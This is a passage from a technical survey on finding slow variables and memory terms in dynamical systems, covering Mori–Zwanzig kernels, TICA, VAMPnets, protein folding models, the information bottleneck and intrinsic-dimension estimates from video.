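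The correction comes from the memory term. The kernel is very brief because the particle settles quickly across the valley, but its area depends on the valley's slope h at that x. In Hudson and Li's approximation, the memory cancels a fraction h²/(1 + h²) of the pull. This fraction is zero where the slope is zero and 90 per cent where the slope is 3, so at the steeper point, apart from a thermal correction, the particle drifts ten times more slowly than it would under the average force alone. Because the kernel is brief, the forecaster can ignore the particle's history, but still needs a memory term that varies with x.

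### How the noise determines the memory

The kernel and the noise are not independent. Under Mori's projection, with averages taken over a long trajectory, they satisfy the fluctuation-dissipation relation. For a single variable x, writing the memory term with a minus sign as −∫₀ᵗ K(s) x(t − s) ds, the relation is

K(s) = ⟨F(s) F(0)⟩/⟨x²⟩.

The memory kernel at lag s is thus the correlation between noise values separated by s, divided by the mean square of x. The kernel lasts as long as the noise stays correlated, so modeling the noise as independent random kicks is a mistake unless the kernel vanishes instantly.

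In Brownian motion, water molecules push a suspended particle about at random and also slow it down when it moves. Both effects come from the same molecular impacts, so the strength and timing of one determine those of the other.

We can check this by hand for the oscillator. Its noise is v(0), which doesn't change with the lag, so the relation gives K = ⟨v²⟩/⟨x²⟩. For x = a cos(wt), the mean square of x is a²/2 and that of v is a²w²/2, so K = w², as found above.

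Physicists usually derive the relation for systems in thermal equilibrium. Lin and colleagues show that it also holds away from equilibrium if the averages are taken over a long trajectory and the observables stay bounded. The relation doesn't apply to the running example, which decays to rest and so has no lasting fluctuations to average. In *Mori–Zwanzig mode decomposition*, Woodward, Lin and colleagues (2025) treat the relation as a condition that any method for learning these terms from data must meet.

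### Extracting the kernel from data

Lin and colleagues extract the kernel from recordings taken at equal intervals. Let g_n be the vector of chosen variables at step n. In discrete time, the Mori–Zwanzig equation becomes

g_(n+1) = Ω0 g_n + Ω1 g_(n−1) + ... + Ωn g_0 + W_n.

Each Ω is a matrix, and the residual W_n is orthogonal to the starting values, which means that the average of W_n times g_0 is zero. Multiplying the equation by the transpose of g_0 and averaging therefore removes the residual. Write C_n for the average of g_n times the transpose of g_0, the correlation matrix at a lag of n steps. The matrices then follow one after another:

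Ω0 = C_1 C_0⁻¹

Ω1 = (C_2 − Ω0 C_1) C_0⁻¹

Ω2 = (C_3 − Ω0 C_2 − Ω1 C_1) C_0⁻¹

and so on. The first matrix is the one that least squares gives when it fits each value to the one before, a standard way to approximate the Koopman operator. The others add the memory. Subtracting the fitted terms from the recording leaves the residuals, and the forecaster can check them against the fluctuation-dissipation relation.

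The running example shows what the later matrices contribute. Suppose only x is visible, one step is one time unit, and the averages run over many starts in which x and y are uncorrelated. The matrices are then single numbers:

| | e = 0.01 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the present x | 0.605 | 0.464 |
| Weight on x one step earlier | 0.0018 | 0.080 |
| Weight on x two steps earlier | 0.000006 | 0.037 |
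| Average x after five steps, from x = 1 | 0.083 | 0.116 |
| Forecast from the first weight alone | 0.081 | 0.021 |

With e = 1, the first weight gives the best one-step forecast of x from x alone, but applying it five times gives less than a fifth of the true average. With e = 0.01, the error from doing the same is only 2 per cent. A rollout can therefore be badly wrong even when each step is the best forecast possible without memory.

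Lin and colleagues tested the method on the Lorenz '96 model, a chaotic system of 20 variables arranged in a ring. They tracked four of the variables and a constant, recording them every 0.01 time units for 100,000 time units. The memory kernel lasted longer than the system's Lyapunov time of 0.62, in which small errors grow about 2.7-fold, and its shape was probably too complicated for a simple formula to capture. The fluctuation-dissipation relation held, and forecasts that used the past were more accurate than forecasts from the present alone.

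The present-value term can be misleading on its own. In the same test, it implied that each tracked variable would keep 95 to 100 per cent of its value over 0.3 time units, but the regression matrix for that interval, which includes the effect of the memory, gave 28 to 33 per cent.

The method assumes noiseless recordings of a deterministic system whose rules do not change over time. Vijaywargiya and Biros study when recordings of a linear system determine a unique kernel. If the rules are fixed, recordings of the chosen variables are enough, provided the starting values of the discarded variables and any outside forcing are also known. If the rules change over time, these recordings no longer determine the kernel, and the fit must also assume that the kernel varies smoothly.

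Memory terms resemble delay embedding, which adds past values to the list of variables and fits all their weights together. The resulting weights differ, however. In the running example with e = 1, delay embedding predicts the next x exactly from the current and previous x, with weights of 0.927 and −0.135. The Mori–Zwanzig weights in the table are all positive and continue indefinitely, because each one corrects only the error left by the earlier ones.

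Delay embedding looks better in this tiny noiseless system, but fitting all its weights together can cause overfitting in larger systems. When Woodward and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated airflow over a cone at six times the speed of sound, the version with Mori–Zwanzig memory was more robust and less prone to overfitting.

### Particles in turbulence

Turbulence is a demanding test because it has no clear gap between fast and slow motions. A small particle drifting in a turbulent fluid responds to eddies of many sizes, and its acceleration is occasionally extreme. *Data-driven Mori-Zwanzig modeling of Lagrangian particle dynamics in turbulent flows* (de Wit, Gabbana and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the motion of such particles without simulating the fluid.

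The training data came from a full simulation on a grid of 1,024³ points. The Taylor-scale Reynolds number, which measures how turbulent the flow is, was about 310. The model tracks a particle's acceleration and the velocity gradients around it. Neural networks replace the matrices Ω. The first network predicts the next step from the present and some delayed values, the second fits the remaining error from the state one step earlier, and so on.

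The main results come from a model trained on 5 million trajectories. In long rollouts, the mean square of the acceleration came within 2 per cent of the true value, and the fourth moment, which depends heavily on rare extremes, came within 14 per cent. The model was trained on forecasts of only half a Kolmogorov time, the time scale of the smallest eddies. The distribution of accelerations was still accurate after 130 Kolmogorov times, although individual paths stayed accurate for only about one because the flow is chaotic.

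A model of the same size without memory did worse. It got the distribution wrong and, above all, failed to reproduce how acceleration at one moment relates to acceleration later. Making it larger hardly helped, so the problem was its lack of information about the past. The comparison doesn't show which kind of memory mattered, because the successful model had both delayed values and Mori–Zwanzig terms, while the other had neither.

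### Many states instead of one coordinate

Chemists have often projected the motion of a large molecule onto one or two coordinates, such as the distance between its ends. If the molecule has five slow processes, a single distance can represent at most some mixture of them, and the rest remain among the discarded variables. The memory kernel then lasts about as long as those processes do, and the forecaster has to estimate its whole shape from data. Many studies assume it is exponential, but Weare and Dinner (2026), in *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data*, report that more flexible fits suggest it has no simple universal form.

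A Markov state model instead divides the molecule's possible shapes into many states, often hundreds, and counts how often the molecule passes from one to another within a fixed lag time. This is also a projection, but onto a much larger set of functions, because it can represent any quantity that is roughly constant within each state. With well-chosen states, these quantities include good approximations to all five slow processes. The discarded part is then mostly motion within states, which dies out quickly, so the memory is short.

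Some memory remains, since a molecule that has just entered a state may be near the state's edge and likely to turn back. The usual remedy is to lengthen the lag until this memory has decayed, but that leaves fewer independent segments in the same data. A quasi-Markov state model keeps a short lag and adds a few memory terms, computed recursively as above. According to *Markov-type state models to describe non-Markovian dynamics* (2024), the simulations need to last only about as long as the kernel for the model to predict much slower changes. The paper also describes practical difficulties in computing the kernel, and other researchers have proposed alternative forms of the equation to address them.

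Weare and Dinner report that the first memory term provides most of the correction. Memory terms cut the required lag about tenfold in a simple three-well system and in a small peptide that switches between left- and right-handed helices. One term was enough in a study of two insulin molecules separating. These methods leave out the noise term, and doing so is safer when the states capture most of the slow motion.

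The states must depend on enough different measurements to capture each slow process, which matters more than the number of states. A forecaster who divides one distance into a thousand intervals can represent almost any function of that distance, but cannot tell apart two shapes that share it. If a slow process changes the shape without changing the distance, the long memory remains.

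## Finding slow variables from time series

A forecaster who has recordings but no equations can search the recordings for slow variables. The basic idea is to compare each moment with the moment a fixed lag time later and look for the combinations of measurements that changed least. Researchers who simulate molecules developed many of the methods, because a simulated protein has thousands of moving atoms but only a few slow changes of shape.

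### Two operators with the same eigenvalues

Suppose many copies of a system start in different states. The transfer operator takes the probability distribution of those states and returns the distribution one lag time later. Its counterpart is the Koopman operator K, introduced earlier, here with a time step of one lag. Klus, Nüske and colleagues (2017), in *Data-driven model reduction and transfer operator approximation*, explain that the two operators are adjoint, which means that they lead to the same averages for any observable g:

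average of g over the later distribution = average of K g over the starting distribution.

They therefore share their eigenvalues, the factors λ by which K multiplies its eigenfunctions. Eigenvalues just below 1 correspond to slow variables. The constant function always has eigenvalue 1 but carries no information about the system, so forecasters usually subtract the mean from every measurement.

Klus and colleagues give the example of a particle carried around a rectangular tank by two neighbouring whirlpools. Without random disturbances, the particle never leaves its half of the tank. With small disturbances, it crosses occasionally, and the slowest eigenfunction is about +1 in one half and −1 in the other. The slow variable is therefore which half the particle is in.

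Long forecasts need only the slow eigenfunctions. If an observable is a sum of eigenfunctions, its forecast after n lag times is the same sum with each term multiplied by λ^n. After 20 lag times, a term with λ = 0.95 keeps 36 per cent of its size, while a term with λ = 0.5 keeps a millionth. The implied timescale converts each eigenvalue to a decay time:

t = −lag / ln λ.

Berger and Jungers (2026), in *Data-driven Koopman mode approximation*, caution that some systems have too few eigenfunctions for such a sum.

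The number of eigenvalues near 1 can exceed the number of slow variables. A particle on a spring in a thick fluid has a single variable, its position x. If x has a decay time of one unit and the lag is also one unit, the eigenvalues are 1 for a constant function, 0.37 for x, 0.14 for a quadratic function of x, 0.05 for a cubic one, and so on. Klus and colleagues recovered almost the same values from 100,000 simulated points. The quadratic function decays twice as fast as x and the cubic three times as fast, but neither adds information for a forecaster who already tracks x. So before adding an eigenfunction to the list of variables, the forecaster should check that it isn't a function of those already there.

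### Why the slowest function has the largest autocorrelation

*A variational approach to modeling slow processes in stochastic dynamical systems* (Noé and Nüske, 2012) turns the search for eigenfunctions into a maximisation problem. Its principle applies to reversible dynamics, such as those of molecules in thermal equilibrium, in which a long recording looks statistically the same when played backwards. Reversibility makes the eigenvalues real and different eigenfunctions uncorrelated.

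The proof is short. Take any function f with mean 0 and variance 1, and write it as

f = a2 ψ2 + a3 ψ3 + ...,

where ψ2 is the slowest eigenfunction after the constant, ψ3 is the next slowest, and all have variance 1. Since f has variance 1, the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. The eigenfunctions also remain uncorrelated across the lag, so the autocorrelation of f is

a2² λ2 + a3² λ3 + ...

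This is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it can't exceed the largest of them, λ2. It reaches λ2 when f is ψ2. To find ψ3, one repeats the search among functions uncorrelated with ψ2.

The principle also implies that, with unlimited data, a poor choice of functions can only make the slow processes look faster than they are. But when data is limited, a flexible model can find a function that happened to change little during the recording, so the estimated timescale may be too long.

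### From a recording to a list of timescales

Time-lagged independent component analysis, or TICA, applies this principle to weighted sums of measured features. *Physically-Relevant Information Learning in High-Dimensional Time-Derivatives Spaces* (2026) notes its wide use on molecular simulations and other high-dimensional time series. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose features, such as the distances and angles within a molecule, and subtract their means. Call the vector of features z.
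2. Choose a lag time and compute two correlation matrices like those in the previous section: C(0) for no lag and C(lag) for the chosen one.
3. Find the weights a that maximise the autocorrelation of the sum a·z. For reversible dynamics, they solve the generalised eigenvalue problem C(lag) a = λ C(0) a, as *Deep learning the slow modes for rare events sampling* (2021) sets out.
4. Convert each eigenvalue to an implied timescale.
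5. Sort the timescales and look for a spectral gap, a clear drop between a few long ones and the rest.

To apply this to the running example, the system needs a source of fluctuations, because otherwise it decays to rest. Let random kicks add variance to x at a rate of 2 per time unit and to y at a rate of 100. With e = 0.01, this choice makes the dynamics reversible. A long recording then gives the following matrices, with rows separated by semicolons:

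C(0) = (2, 1; 1, 1)

C(0.1) = (1.903, 0.956; 0.956, 0.481)

C(0.1) C(0)⁻¹ = (0.9467, 0.0095; 0.4757, 0.0048)

The last matrix has eigenvalues 0.9515 and about 0.00004, so the implied timescales are 2.01 and 0.00995. The equations give decay rates of 0.4975 and 100.5, whose reciprocals match these timescales. The two timescales differ by a factor of about 200, so one slow variable is enough. With e = 1, the timescales would be 3.41 and 0.59, which differ by only a factor of about six.

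The slow coordinate, x + 0.01005y, comes from the left eigenvector. It includes a small contribution from y because y still affects x before settling. The right eigenvector, (1, 0.5025), points along the slow manifold y = 0.5025x. Klus and colleagues explain that dynamic mode decomposition, a method from fluid dynamics, computes right eigenvectors of the same matrix. It therefore gives the pattern in which a slow process appears, whereas TICA gives the quantity to track.

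As the equations showed, x alone is almost as good as the slow coordinate. Their autocorrelations at this lag are 0.95144 and 0.95147, respectively. The autocorrelation of y is 0.48, because about half of its variance comes from following x.

The fast timescale would be hard to measure at this lag. The sampling error of a correlation is about 1/√N for N independent pairs of observations, so detecting an eigenvalue of 0.00004 would take more than 500 million pairs. At a lag of 0.01 the same eigenvalue is 0.37, and a few hundred pairs would give a rough estimate. But a very short lag makes slow eigenvalues hard to tell from 1. In a reduced description, it also keeps the memory discussed in the previous section.

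### Principal components and slow features

Principal component analysis ranks combinations by variance and ignores the order of the observations. Suppose a recording contains a slow variable with variance 1 and an independent fast one with variance 100. At the chosen lag, their autocorrelations are 0.95 and 0. Principal component analysis puts the fast variable first, because it accounts for 99 per cent of the variance. For TICA, the matrices are

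C(0) = (1, 0; 0, 100) and C(lag) = (0.95, 0; 0, 0),

so the eigenvalues are 0.95 for the slow variable and 0 for the fast one. C(0) appears on the other side of the eigenvalue equation and cancels the effect of scale. Measuring a distance in different units therefore changes the principal components but not the TICA timescales.

Slow feature analysis is a close relative of TICA. It looks for functions with mean 0 and variance 1 that change as little as possible from one frame to the next. In a stationary recording,

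average of (f(t + lag) − f(t))² = 2 − 2 × (autocorrelation of f at that lag).

Minimising the change is therefore the same as maximising the autocorrelation. With linear features and reversible dynamics, slow feature analysis is TICA with a lag of one frame.

A lag of one frame can be a poor choice for ranking variables by autocorrelation when the measurements are noisy. Suppose a variable hardly changes over 20 frames, but camera noise makes up half of its recorded variance. Its autocorrelation is then about 0.5 at any lag from 1 to 20 frames. A cleanly measured fast variable might have an autocorrelation of 0.9 after one frame and 0.12 after 20. The fast variable would then wrongly rank as slower at a lag of one frame, but a lag of 20 frames would give the correct order.

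### Irreversible dynamics and the VAMP score

Many systems are irreversible because they circulate in preferred directions, as winds, ocean currents and most machines do. The running example becomes irreversible if only y receives random kicks. The matrix C(0.1) C(0)⁻¹ stays the same, because the kicks average to zero, but the variance of y is now 51 times that of x. The autocorrelation of x rises to 0.9562, above the slow eigenvalue of 0.9515. So the variational principle no longer holds, and the function with the largest autocorrelation is no longer the slow eigenfunction.

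This matters because analysts often average C(lag) with its transpose to make the eigenvalues real. Klus and colleagues point out that this amounts to averaging the recording with a time-reversed copy. In the irreversible example, the averaging gives x alone as the slow coordinate, with a timescale of 2.23 instead of 2.01. At a lag of 1, the timescale is only 1 per cent too long, but the coordinate is still x.

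The variational approach for Markov processes, or VAMP, avoids the problem by using two sets of functions, one for the present and one for the future. Mardt, Pasquali and colleagues (2017), in *VAMPnets for deep learning of molecular kinetics*, define the VAMP-2 score as

R = ‖C00^(−1/2) C01 C11^(−1/2)‖².

Here C00 is the covariance matrix of the present functions, C11 is the covariance matrix of the future functions, and C01 contains the covariances between the two sets. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. The score is highest when the functions span the leading singular functions of the Koopman operator, which are the pairs of present and future functions with the strongest correlations. For reversible dynamics, the two functions in each pair are the same eigenfunction of the operator.

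In the irreversible example, the best pair of functions is x + 0.01005y now and x − 0.00985y later, with a correlation of 0.961. The present function is the slow coordinate found earlier, so it's the one to store. The future function differs because the latest kicks to y have already moved x a little. Subtracting some of y removes part of that unpredictable movement.

VAMP ranks functions by how well they predict something one lag later, so a highly ranked function is not always slow. For example, when a wheel turns at constant speed, the horizontal position of a mark on it has no correlation with its own value a quarter turn later, but it exactly predicts the mark's vertical position at that time. With a lag of a quarter turn, VAMP gives this pair the maximum correlation of 1, while a search for large autocorrelation would reject both positions.

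### Neural networks

TICA can find only weighted sums of its input features. A VAMPnet replaces the weighted sums with a neural network. One copy of the network processes the observation at time t and another processes the observation one lag later. Training adjusts the network to raise the VAMP-2 score of the two outputs.

Mardt and colleagues note that a network which gives the same output for every observation predicts its next output perfectly but retains no information, so minimising the prediction error would not find the slow variables. The VAMP-2 score prevents this collapse because it requires linearly independent functions and divides out their variances. Berger and Jungers describe the same risk in JEPA world models.

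Other methods prevent collapse by training a decoder to recover the full state from the network's outputs. Berger and Jungers object that this needs more outputs as the system grows, even if only a few of its modes are slow. They instead use power iteration, which repeatedly applies the Koopman operator to several functions and fits networks to the results. Each round shrinks the fast parts more than the slow ones, so the functions come to span the slow modes. Occasionally orthogonalising the functions keeps them from becoming copies of one another. They also warn that restricting the operator to a limited set of functions can create spurious eigenfunctions, a problem that power iteration does not remove.

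Researchers have a few ways to notice when a network has gone wrong:

- The score on data withheld from training stops rising while the training score continues to rise.
- An eigenvalue is negative. For reversible molecular dynamics, *Nonlinear Discovery of Slow Molecular Modes using State-Free Reversible VAMPnets* (2019) treats this as a sign that the data or the model cannot resolve the mode.
- The slowest timescale is at least ten times longer than the one from a conventional TICA-based model. Michael O'Connor and Xuhui Huang give this rule of thumb for their own deep-learning method in Zuckerman, Bowman and colleagues (2026), *LiveCoMS Roundtable*, a collection of short contributions by specialists in the field.

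### The folding of Trp-cage

Trp-cage is a designed protein of 20 residues that folds within microseconds. D.E. Shaw Research simulated a mutant of it in water at 290 K for 208 microseconds and saved about a million snapshots, one every 0.2 nanoseconds. Sidky, Chen and Ferguson (2019), in *High-resolution Markov state models for the dynamics of Trp-cage miniprotein*, searched these snapshots for slow variables.

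They first compared features and found that torsion angles combined with the distances between pairs of alpha carbons (one per residue) gave a higher VAMP-2 score than angles alone, distances alone or atomic coordinates. They then trained a variant of the VAMPnet that learns the slow eigenfunctions of reversible dynamics directly, with a lag of 20 nanoseconds. With more than seven outputs, the gap between the training score and the score on withheld data widened, so they kept seven slow coordinates.

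They then used these coordinates to build a Markov state model with 100 states and a lag of 10 nanoseconds. Its transition matrix had eight long timescales, followed by a gap, so they built a model with nine long-lived groups of shapes. The protein spends about 17 per cent of its time folded and 69 per cent in a compact, disordered form. Almost all folding passes through this disordered form.

The slowest process is folding and unfolding. When Sidky and colleagues merged the nine groups into two, folding took 14.0 microseconds on average and unfolding took 3.0, close to the 14.4 and 3.1 in the original analysis of the simulation. A two-state process with these mean times has a relaxation time of 1/(1/14.0 + 1/3.0), or about 2.5 microseconds. The next process, which involves torsion angles, takes about 1 microsecond, and the fastest of the eight takes about 0.1.

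Without the torsion angles, the TICA-based model missed the 1-microsecond process completely. The network still found it, because nonlinear combinations of the distances contain enough information about the angles. The network's slowest timescale also stopped changing with the lag time at about one-fifth of the lag time that the TICA-based model or an ordinary VAMPnet needed.

The folding times were estimated from few events. By Sidky and colleagues' definition, the protein folded or unfolded only 12 times in 208 microseconds, while a definition based on structural similarity gave 31 folding transitions. Another analysis of the same simulation found different mean times, 8.4 microseconds to fold and 1.9 to unfold, perhaps because it defined the states differently. So the choice of variable changed the estimated rates by more than a third.

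### Current practice

*Machine Learning for Molecular Dynamics on Long Timescales* (2018) predicted that methods such as VAMPnets would eventually dominate the field, but they haven't yet. In the roundtable, Vincent Voelz writes that TICA remains popular partly because its results are easier to interpret, and the editors report no consensus on what makes an ideal model. Gerhard Stock regards the choice of input features as arguably the most important step. In a simulation of the enzyme T4 lysozyme, about 90 per cent of some 400 contact distances were uncorrelated with the rest, and a group of about 30 captured the enzyme's opening and closing.

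Voelz also warns that the slowest motion is often not the one of interest. If a protein unfolds in only one of many simulations, TICA and VAMP treat that event as an important slow process, and someone has to remove it by hand. In an example with nine energy wells, Edina Rosta and Ahmed Fadhluddin chose extra forces to speed up the slowest relaxation. The whole system relaxed 1,308 times faster, but a particular transition they had selected became slightly slower. Forces chosen for that transition made it 947 times faster.

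A researcher interested in one transition can therefore look for its committor, the probability that a system in a given state will reach the end state before returning to the starting state. Weare and Dinner centre their review on the committor and describe a study of a protein segment that responds to voltage, based on 415 microseconds of simulation. Plotting free energy against the electric charge that the segment moves, which experimenters can measure, suggested two states. Plotting free energy against the committor showed five, including three intermediates that were not visible in the first plot.

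Estimating the committor also doesn't require a simulation long enough to contain the whole transition. The insulin study from the previous section estimated a timescale of about 100 milliseconds from 94 microseconds of data, using 5-nanosecond trajectories that started at many points along the transition. Weare and Dinner argue that such starting points should cover the region between A and B well, because an ordinary simulation spends almost all its time near A or B. For the models they analyse, the data needed then grows at most as the cube of the energy barrier, whereas it grows exponentially if each trajectory runs until it reaches A or B.

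Researchers have also recently tried to learn the features themselves. *Hierarchical geometric deep learning enables scalable analysis of molecular dynamics* (2025) trains graph networks, which pass information between neighbouring parts of a molecule, and compares them by VAMP-2 score. Weare and Dinner see such networks as a promising replacement for hand-picked features, but say that training them stably and interpreting them are open problems.

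Another approach is to learn an emulator that advances the molecule by one lag time and then apply it repeatedly, much as a world model produces a rollout. Weare and Dinner report that these emulators often lose statistical accuracy over the times needed to sample rare events. They expect a fix to require better data from the transition regions and some treatment of memory.

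## Choosing variables when time scales overlap

Time-lagged analysis ends with a search for a gap between a few long timescales and the rest. Some systems, such as the climate, ecosystems and turbulent flows, have no such gap because many connected processes run at overlapping speeds. Their timescales decrease gradually, so a forecaster who wants to keep only the slow variables has no clear cutoff.

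In *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems*, Schmitt, Koch-Janusz and colleagues (2023) propose keeping the variables that carry the most information about the future, as measured by mutual information. The mutual information I(A; B) is the average number of bits by which knowing B reduces uncertainty about A, and it is zero when A and B are independent.

Suppose a system consists of independent Gaussian variables with decay times of 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, each 20 per cent shorter than the last. A variable with decay time T has an autocorrelation of exp(−t/T) after a time t, so its present value gives −½ log₂(1 − exp(−2t/T)) bits about its later value:

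| Decay time | Bits about 5 time units ahead | Bits about 20 time units ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.0133 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.0049 |
| 6.4 | 0.17 | 0.0014 |
| 5.1 | 0.11 | 0.0003 |
| 4.1 | 0.07 | 0.00004 |
| All variables | 0.98 | 0.020 |

A model needs five variables to keep 90 per cent of the available information at the shorter horizon, and two at the longer one. The forecast horizon and an accuracy target therefore give a cutoff even though there is no gap between the timescales. In a real system the variables are neither independent nor known in advance, so the forecaster has to search for them.

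### The information bottleneck

Write X_t for the full state and H_t for a compressed version of it. An encoder assigns a value of H to each state, possibly with some randomness. Schmitt and colleagues choose the encoder that minimises

I(H_t; X_t) − β I(H_t; X_(t+dt)).

The first term is the number of bits H contains about the present state, which should be small. The second is the number of bits H provides about the state a time dt later, which should be large. The number β sets how many bits of storage one bit of prediction is worth. This is a case of the information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 1999 for compressing one signal while preserving its information about another.

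H can't contain more information about the future than about the present, from which it is computed. If β is below 1, the best encoder therefore assigns values of H at random, regardless of the state. This stays true as β rises until it reaches a threshold above 1, where H begins to depend on one feature of the state. At higher thresholds, H begins to depend on more features. Between thresholds, raising β mainly removes noise from the features H already includes.

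For a system in equilibrium, a feature that is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ enters the representation when β exceeds 1/λ². The running example here uses a lag of one time unit and random kicks that make it reversible. With e = 0.01, the slow coordinate enters at β = 2.7 and the fast one at about 10^87, so any practical β keeps only the slow one. With e = 1, the thresholds are 1.8 and 30. The bottleneck sets these thresholds, but the forecaster still has to choose β by deciding whether the second variable improves prediction enough to justify tracking it.

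An earlier version for linear systems, the past–future information bottleneck, compresses a system's past inputs while keeping the information they carry about its future outputs. According to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), each value of β gives one best number of state variables.

### Variables first, dynamics later

A reduced model has an encoder that computes the reduced variables H from the full state, a rule that advances H in time, and a decoder that turns the later H into a forecast of the full state. Training all three together is difficult. Schmitt and colleagues prove that, if mutual information measures the forecast's accuracy, the forecaster can choose the encoder separately from the other two parts.

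The proof rests on the data processing inequality, which says that processing a variable can't add information to it. Hence

I(decoded forecast; X_(t+dt)) ≤ I(advanced H; X_(t+dt)) ≤ I(H_t; X_(t+dt)).

If the rule and decoder lose no information, both inequalities become equalities. The best encoder therefore maximizes the last quantity for a given size of H, and the forecaster can fit the rule afterwards, for instance with SINDy.

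The proof doesn't guarantee a simple rule, or one that works without memory. Schmitt and colleagues applied the method to the sine-Gordon equation, a wave equation, with driving and damping that produced motion combining two frequencies. The states then lie on a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface. Two latent variables captured nearly all the predictive information, but the neural network had cut the torus open to flatten it, so the variables jumped whenever the system crossed the cut. With three variables, the latent surface was about two-dimensional everywhere. SINDy's error was lowest with four variables, which it modeled as two independent linear oscillators with frequencies of 1.5 and 8.7. The two extra variables added almost no information but made the equations far simpler.

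Chung and Tiomkin (2026), in *Dynamics Aware Past-Future Information Bottleneck*, found a related problem in the linear version. In a linear system, an input's effect on a later output depends only on the total delay between them. The standard solution ignores this constraint, so in general no linear system of any size could produce that solution. Forcing it into a linear system afterwards loses information.

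Chung and Tiomkin therefore impose the constraint during the search. They tested both methods on two masses connected by springs, using five random input sequences. At β = 2.06, the root-mean-square error of the predicted trajectories was 1.59 with the constraint and 8.33 without it. At β = 2.40, the errors were 1.36 and 5.65. The constrained solutions also stayed close to the theoretical limit on predictive information. The test covered one small system with four state variables, but it suggests that a forecaster who needs a particular kind of model should specify it before choosing the variables.

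### When the most predictive variable is the slowest

Schmitt and colleagues also show that, just above the first threshold, the bottleneck's best encoder depends on the state only through the slowest non-constant eigenfunction.

The bottleneck groups together states that have similar futures. The probability of each future is a sum with one term for each eigenfunction of the present state, and each term is multiplied by that eigenfunction's eigenvalue. The slowest eigenfunction has the largest eigenvalue, so it makes the most difference to the future and is the first to improve prediction enough to justify storing it. To prove this, Schmitt and colleagues start from the encoder that keeps nothing and find the first small change that lowers the objective as β rises. Just above the threshold, H is still mostly noise, which they remove by taking the most probable value of H for each state.

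The theorem assumes Markovian dynamics and a statistical steady state. It also assumes separate eigenvalues, with the third and later modes decaying much faster than the first two. Any continuous part of the spectrum must be negligible, which a little noise usually ensures.

For systems in equilibrium, the result is exact. In systems that circulate, the second eigenfunction also contributes, by an amount that depends on its overlap with the first and on exp(−Γ dt), where Γ is the difference between their decay rates. With decay times of 10 and 8, Γ is 0.025, and the exponential factor is 0.88 at a horizon of 5. The factor falls below 0.1 only at a horizon of about 92, when the slowest variable has decayed to 0.01 per cent of its initial value. So when time scales overlap in an irreversible system, the most predictive variable may be a mixture of slow eigenfunctions. Such a mixture is still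 reasonable to track, but the forecaster shouldn't assume it is the slowest variable.

The other assumptions can fail too. If the system is not in a steady state, as in a warming climate, its eigenfunctions may no longer describe its long-term behaviour. If the recording shows only part of the state, the observed dynamics have memory. The usual remedy is to give the encoder several successive observations.

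### Clouds and bacteria

Solving the bottleneck exactly requires the probability of every future state given every present state, and these probabilities are unknown for a video. Schmitt and colleagues instead train a neural network with a contrastive loss, which rewards it for distinguishing each frame's true future from the futures of other frames.

Their atmospheric test used a satellite film of clouds near Guadalupe Island, downloaded from YouTube. Air flowing past the island sheds vortices on alternate sides. The film has only 62 frames and covers less than one full oscillation, but two latent variables captured the oscillation. The image patterns these variables responded to had the expected symmetry, in which the two sides of the wake mirror each other with a shift downstream. In a similar simulated flow, with about 100,000 pixels, the network's patterns resembled the leading mode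 from dynamic mode decomposition. These tests show that the method works on messy images, but they are weaker evidence about overlapping time scales because one regular oscillation dominates both flows.

The cyanobacteria experiment is closer to the problem. In a growing colony, the cells divide and push one another around while a daily clock makes each cell brighten and dim. The data were hourly fluorescence images of ten colonies. Schmitt and colleagues cropped them to the colony's interior and gave the network pairs of images taken three hours apart, because one can't tell from a single image whether a cell is brightening or dimming. The network had to predict eight hours ahead.

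Two latent variables captured almost all the predictive information that the network could find, and each colony traced loops in the plane they formed. Some loops were much wider than others. Cells brightened and dimmed together in colonies with wide loops, but were out of step in those with narrow loops. The radius therefore measured synchronisation, although the network had not been trained to find it. Schmitt and colleagues did this analysis before they knew how the colonies differed. They later learned that the experimenters had used different concentrations of theophylline to change the production of the clock proteins, and the two groups of colonies matched high and low concentrations.

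On the same images, principal components, dynamic mode decomposition, diffusion maps and several autoencoders gave less orderly pictures. That comparison was made by eye on one dataset, and Schmitt and colleagues still advise trying the fast linear methods first.

### How many variables are enough?

The bottleneck can also help decide when to stop adding variables, by increasing the size of H until the information about the future levels off. Schmitt and colleagues illustrate this with a particle in a landscape of two large wells, each divided into two small ones. With weak noise, the particle rarely leaves its small well, so four labels are useful and give about two bits. With strong noise in the same landscape, it soon forgets which small well it started in, and two labels give nearly all the available information, about one bit.

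In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) use a geometric method to estimate a system's intrinsic dimension from video alone. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of variables that fully describes the system's state. They studied nine systems, ranging from a pendulum to a lava lamp and a fire.

They first trained a network to predict the next two frames from the current two, passing the information through a latent of 64 or 8,192 numbers. The latents of a simple system fill only a thin surface within that large space. To find the surface's dimension, Chen and colleagues used a method by Levina and Bickel, which relies on how quickly neighbours accumulate around a point. On a line, doubling the search radius doubles the number of neighbours. On a plane, it quadruples the number, and in d dimensions it multiplies it by 2^d. If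 T_j is the distance from a point to its jth nearest neighbour, the estimate at that point is

d = (k − 2) / [log(T_k/T_1) + log(T_k/T_2) + ... + log(T_k/T_(k−1))],

and combining the estimates from many points gives a value for the whole system.

Chen and colleagues rounded their estimates to the nearest even number, because positions and velocities come in pairs, and got the right answer for every system whose dimension they knew. Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition*, reran the method without rounding and compared it with their own, called TIDE:

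| System | True dimension | Chen and colleagues' method | TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction–diffusion pattern | 2 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| Circular motion | 2 | 2.10 | 2.13 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 3.52 | 4.02 |
| Elastic double pendulum | 6 | 4.46 | 6.00 |
| Swing stick | 4 | 3.86 | 4.26 |
| Air dancer | unknown | 4.29 | 3.60 |
| Lava lamp | unknown | 5.05 | 4.99 |
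| Fire | unknown | 10.39 | 8.01 |

Both methods do well on two-dimensional systems. For the elastic double pendulum, the rerun of the older method gives 4.46, which rounds to 4 instead of 6. The estimates for the fire differ by more than two, and there is no true value to check them against.

### Neural state variables

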